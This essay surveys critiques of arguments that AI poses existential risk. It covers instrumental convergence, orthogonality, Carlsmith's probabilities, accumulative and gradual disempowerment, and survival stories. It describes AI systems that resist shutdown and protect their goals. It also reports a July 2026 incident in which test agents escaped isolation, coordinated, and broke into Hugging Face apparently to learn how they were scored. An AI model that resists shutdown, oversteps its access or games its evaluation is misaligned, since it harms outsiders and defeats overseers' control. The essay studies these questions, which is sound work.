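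Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears took over that month's debate, as they seem to do about once a year. He thinks talk of superintelligent entities misdirects public concern and hinders good law. Some of this language may do so, but a real incident set off the debate.

Lawmakers have moved more slowly than AI companies. Most of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them until December 2027. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, the rate that several estimates suggest for recent years, it will grow sixteenfold during the delay. The delay may matter less than that growth suggests, because the rules cover uses such as hiring and lending, which change more slowly than the models do. New York's RAISE Act instead applies to the developers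 of the models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

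## What the critiques do to arguments for existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The best-known argument that AI could cause one grew out of the singularity hypothesis, so a reader who doubts that hypothesis may wonder how much of the danger remains.

### The argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Good mentioned extermination in 1959 without explaining why a machine would bring it about. Bostrom and Yudkowsky supplied an explanation. As Thorstad presents it, their argument goes roughly like this:

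1. Self-improving AI becomes superintelligent quickly, in anything from minutes to a few years.
2. The project that gets there first has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world.
3. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, that is, any goal pursued for its own sake. This is the orthogonality thesis.
4. Whatever its final goal, an intelligent system will probably find it useful to stay switched on, protect its goal from change and gain resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
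5. So unless people take effective precautions, a superintelligence may well pursue a goal that leaves no room for them, and succeed.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells Bostrom's usual illustration, in which somebody gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The superintelligence kills people without malice, because they might switch it off and because it can make paperclips out of their bodies.

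The critiques bear on different steps:

| Step | Critiques that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Rapid superintelligence | Ideas get harder to find, research has bottlenecks, and intelligence may not be one quantity |
| Decisive advantage | Ability does not automatically bring power, and a slow takeoff leaves time for rivals |
| Orthogonality | "Intelligence" may mean different things in different steps, or intelligent beings may discover what is right |
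| Instrumental convergence | Machines may have no motives, or engineers may build tools that don't pursue goals |
| Catastrophe | People may find ways to control the system |

The table omits the arguments about uploading and the value of death because someone can accept them and still expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. This includes the views that a backup would be a different person and that Elina Makropulos was right to die.

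Drexler raised the possibility of tools without goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports his suggestion that a growing collection of specialised AI tools could become superhuman at research without containing any agent that makes long-term plans. It also reports Bostrom and Gwern's worry that competing companies would find agents too useful to resist. Companies now sell AI agents that work for hours on their own, so Bostrom and Gwern were right about the incentive to build them.

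The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that strange goals are possible, not that they are likely. Anyone who argues from it that catastrophe is probable must also show that the methods engineers actually use tend to produce dangerous goals. Developers train today's systems on human writing and then on human approval. This might give the systems something like human values or only teach them to appear to have such values, and philosophers can't settle which by analysing the concept of intelligence.

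### Searle on machines without motives

Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes his main argument. Searle wrote that computers have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". His reasoning was roughly:

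1. The danger is that a superintelligence will set out to destroy us from malicious motives.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves.

Searle considered the objection that only behaviour matters. In the passage quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom*, an online discussion of the review, he accepts that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or win at chess. But he thinks malice is different, because it has to be real.

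That is true of malice, but the paperclip argument doesn't require any. In the same review, Searle said it was easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. By his own account, those robots would kill people without having any motives. He could reply that the programmer supplies the motive, but the risk argument concerns harmful behaviour from machines whose programmers supplied a harmless one.

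The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explains that a system optimising for some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a delivery firm asks a program for the fastest routes but forgets to mention speed limits. The program may well plan for vans to drive through villages at ninety miles an hour, and the plan would be dangerous whether or not the program felt anything. Russell worries that a far more capable system would make very effective decisions towards a badly specified goal, and that it would protect itself and acquire resources because doing so helps with almost any task.

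Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. He wrote that his definition of superintelligence makes no assumption about consciousness, and that whether a machine has "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns. To defeat Bostrom's argument, Searle would have to show that unconscious machines can't plan well enough to be dangerous, and his Chinese room argument doesn't show that.

If Searle is right about consciousness, the catastrophe would arguably be worse, because the machines that inherited the Earth would not be conscious. They could not enjoy it, as some people take comfort in thinking they might.

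### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

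Bostrom defines superintelligence in terms of general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities and more of each, but his orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon try using a single meaning throughout the argument for existential risk and find problems with either one.

Suppose both premises refer to general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, including on moral grounds. Someone raised to believe that the purpose of life is counting grains of sand could ask whether the counting is worthwhile and might stop. A machine that exceeds people in virtually every intellectual respect should be able to do the same, so we can no longer assume that it will keep a foolish goal.

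Suppose intelligence is instrumental in both. A chess program can play better than any human while knowing nothing about the world beyond the board. It becomes dangerous only if it can think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But if it can do that, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should stop before asking whether winning matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

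The comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion. The general takes a wider view and gives up the battle, but her final goal is still to win the war. A machine could likewise take into account the off switch, the electricity supply and its opponents' psychology while chess remained its only goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, develops a reply along these lines. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its goal, that standard is its current one. A paperclip maximiser that considers devoting itself to ecosystems will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its present goal.

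Häggström describes one exception, in which a paperclip maximiser should rewrite its own goal. A more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the same goal. If the maximiser complies, its captor will maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The decision is still instrumental, because the maximiser changes its goal to secure the heap.

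Müller and Cannon also complain that writers on AI risk allow a machine some thoughts but arbitrarily deny it others. An advanced Go program supposedly realises that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but never that doing so has negative utility. Häggström answers that the program can consider both thoughts. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the second thought is false, and we should expect an intelligent system to reject it.

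A critic will say that "negative utility" ought to mean something objective. Häggström thinks this is the best way to escape his reply, but that it requires three disputed philosophical claims:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any agent that knows them will act on them.

If all three are true, a superintelligence will probably abandon its paperclips. It might still not spare us, because objective morality might not favour human survival. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce it, so a perfectly moral machine might replace them with something better. (He suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe goes to pleasure.)

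Häggström doubts the three claims but doesn't rule them out, and concludes that they lower the probability of catastrophe without reducing it to zero. In 2021 he put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent, for reasons that go well beyond this dispute.

Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a single, stable final goal. It isn't obvious that people have one. He thinks people have changes of heart partly because they are confused about what they ultimately want, if they ultimately want anything. But engineers don't write a goal into a modern AI system as they would a rule into a chess program. They train the system, and the result may be a jumble of tendencies that conflict in unfamiliar situations. Such a system might change considerably as it reflected, and we can't tell from Häggström's argument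 whether the change would be for the better.

So Müller and Cannon have found a gap in the short version of the argument. That version needs an extra premise that reflection won't correct a dangerous goal, and Häggström gives a good reason to believe this only for systems with fixed goals. Müller and Cannon still say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, but they don't think superintelligence or a singularity would be the cause.

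### Thorstad's hurdles and Carlsmith's argument

Thorstad's growth objections have a wider effect than the disputes about motives. If superintelligence arrives slowly or never, a single project is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else, and the machines may lack the extraordinary powers that Bostrom ascribes to them. Thorstad therefore welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without a singularity, but says they face three hurdles:

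- **Dominance.** Slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to learn and respond, so it is harder to show that one system will end up in charge.
- **Power.** Less extraordinary systems may be unable to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short.
- **Urgency.** If the danger is distant, today's safety research may not suit tomorrow's systems, and later generations may be richer and better informed.

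The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good test case for the critiques. Carlsmith considers AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He divides the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
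|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
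| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Carlsmith doesn't need one system to dominate, because he counts the combined effect of many. This avoids Thorstad's objection about dominance, but many systems with different goals might obstruct one another as much as they obstruct people. Carlsmith's argument is stronger if many of the systems are copies of one model and share its faults, since companies now run AI as many copies of the same model.

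The hurdle about power remains, almost entirely in the fifth claim. Carlsmith relies on hacking, money, social influence, coordination and access to weapons instead of Bostrom's superpowers. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith doesn't argue at length that these would be enough. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 4 percent, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, gets a total of about half a percent. One possible answer, from a reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, is that AI might supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than all of humanity, even if no single system is orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. That much labour could presumably produce powers that nobody has now, though laboratories, factories and institutions would still slow this work as they slow other research.

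Recent progress has strengthened the case for urgency more than any other part of the argument for existential risk. Thorstad worried that current safety methods might become as irrelevant as those designed for the rule-based AI of the 1980s. But companies already deploy agents that make plans, and they build their most capable systems with broadly the methods that safety researchers are studying. If Carlsmith's first figure rose from 65 to 95 percent, the total would rise only to about 7.5 percent, because the more disputed claims come later.

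### Catastrophe by degrees

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any takeover. In her terms, decisive risk comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as an attack by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller harms that weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated evidence has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would destroy civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that people don't believe will struggle to organise a quarantine.

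A hypothetical example shows why resilience matters. Suppose a civilisation suffers one severe shock every decade and has a 99 percent chance of recovering from each. Its chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent. If its chance of recovering from each shock falls to 90 percent, its chance of surviving the century falls to about 35 percent, even though the shocks are no worse.

Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't require a dominant system, so Thorstad's dominance hurdle doesn't apply. She can also answer the urgency objection, because many of the harms have begun. Power is harder to establish, because her hypothesis requires a collapse from which people never recover, and societies have recovered from terrible things. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in a few years, and Europe's institutions mostly survived. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of harm to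 climate change and describes how failures can spread through connected systems, but she leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. Without an estimate of those thresholds, it is hard to say whether her 2040 scenario is close to permanent collapse or a period of severe but recoverable harm.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the danger that people could lose influence gradually, without any machine rebelling. Governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and pass on ideas. If AI does more of these things, those institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. For instance, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may be less responsive to its citizens, as some oil-rich states have been. Each step in this process could look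 sensible at the time.

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. Most of them don't work or fight, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to offend them. They have votes, property and legal rights, and everyone else might keep these too. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' rights depend on courts, police forces and tax offices staffed by people who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether those rights would last if machines did these jobs instead.

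In this argument, no single AI system has to be powerful enough to defeat humanity, because people hand over power themselves. Kulveit and colleagues therefore avoid Thorstad's questions about dominance and destructive ability, but they have to show that the loss would be permanent and bad enough to count as existential. People who had lost their influence might still live comfortably. If adoption is slow, as the normal-technology view holds, voters would also have decades to notice what was happening and object, though this would help less if they objected only after losing their influence.

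### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, considers an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen.

The chances below are invented. Each is the chance that a story fails if the stories above it have failed. The last column shows these chances for someone who has become much more confident that AI will stop improving.

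| Survival story | What saves humanity | Chance it fails | With more confidence in a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough | 70% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | People stop or ban dangerous research | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us | 40% | 40% |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | 50% | 50% |
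| **All four fail** | | **12.6%** | **1.8%** |

The middle total is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.126. Showing that AI will plateau before it is powerful enough to destroy humanity would greatly lower this estimate, even if views about machine goals stayed the same. But Thorstad mainly doubts that machines will exceed people by orders of magnitude, and systems well short of that might be dangerous in large numbers, so his argument alone would not justify the whole change from 70 to 10 percent.

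By the same arithmetic, the total exceeds 50 percent only if the four chances of failure have a geometric average above about 84 percent, and it falls below 1 percent only if that average is below about 32 percent. Neither position is absurd, but someone who expects doom has to be pessimistic about almost every story, while an optimist needs to be very confident in only one.

Some critics think Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people. One might expect people to deter such systems, much as states deter one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply in print that it is unclear how people could deter something vastly more powerful than they are. They add that they are considering failures over thousands of years, a period in which even states might cause an extinction-level catastrophe. The longer period makes catastrophe more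 probable but weakens the case for urgency, because a danger spread over millennia gives less reason to act this decade. At least one of the three also believes that current language models literally have beliefs and desires, a view sharply opposed to Searle's, but the survival stories don't depend on which view is right.

### What the July 2026 break-in shows

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence on some of these questions. METR found that hundreds of the agents OpenAI was testing took part and had communicated with one another, although the test was supposed to isolate them. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

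The incident shows that, even without an intelligence explosion, AI agents can do unauthorised harm to outsiders while pursuing an ordinary task, and that many can do so together. The harm to Hugging Face did not depend on whether the agents were conscious. The incident also fits instrumental convergence fairly well, since information about the scoring would be useful to almost any system trying to get a high score.

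The break-in is also awkward for Müller and Cannon. The agents looked beyond their assigned task and considered how somebody would judge it, but this wider view did not lead those that took part to conclude that the score didn't justify a break-in. Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that they had warned of damage from instrumental AI, and that these agents were not superintelligent.

The incident is much weaker evidence of existential risk. Breaking into a company's computers falls far short of disempowering humanity, so the incident barely lowers Thorstad's hurdle about power. It also doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal beyond the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents about a week after the attack ended. Optimists can call this successful oversight, while pessimists can point out that it came after the attack and that more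 capable agents might hide better.

### Is existential risk a distraction?

Some critics object mainly to the attention the argument gets. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complaining of a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes. He suggests concentrating on problems supported by better evidence, such as bias, opaque decisions and disruption to jobs. The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, warn that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites similar remarks made by Timnit Gebru in June 2023 and notes that such criticism is common in the media but scholars have rarely developed it systematically.

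People who warn of existential risk have sometimes invited this reaction. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. That comparison may not persuade people who have lost a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm.

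Even if talk of extinction does distract people, that wouldn't make extinction less likely. The objection is about priorities, and it depends partly on whether worrying about one risk makes people worry less about others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more in any case. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or donors, who have limited money. Thorstad reports that belief in the singularity helped move charitable money from global health to the prevention of AI catastrophe, so the people who lost out may have been those who needed health aid rather than those harmed by AI.

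Many remedies would reduce both present harms and existential risk. Requiring companies to record what their agents do, report serious incidents and be able to shut the agents down would help protect a hospital from a faulty scheduling system and the public from a dangerous one. Kasirzadeh argues that present harms are also part of the existential risk, so reducing them helps prevent catastrophe. Other remedies help with only one of the problems. An audit for racial bias in hiring does little to contain a system that copies itself to other computers, and a ban on training the largest models does not help someone who was wrongly refused a mortgage because of a small model's output.
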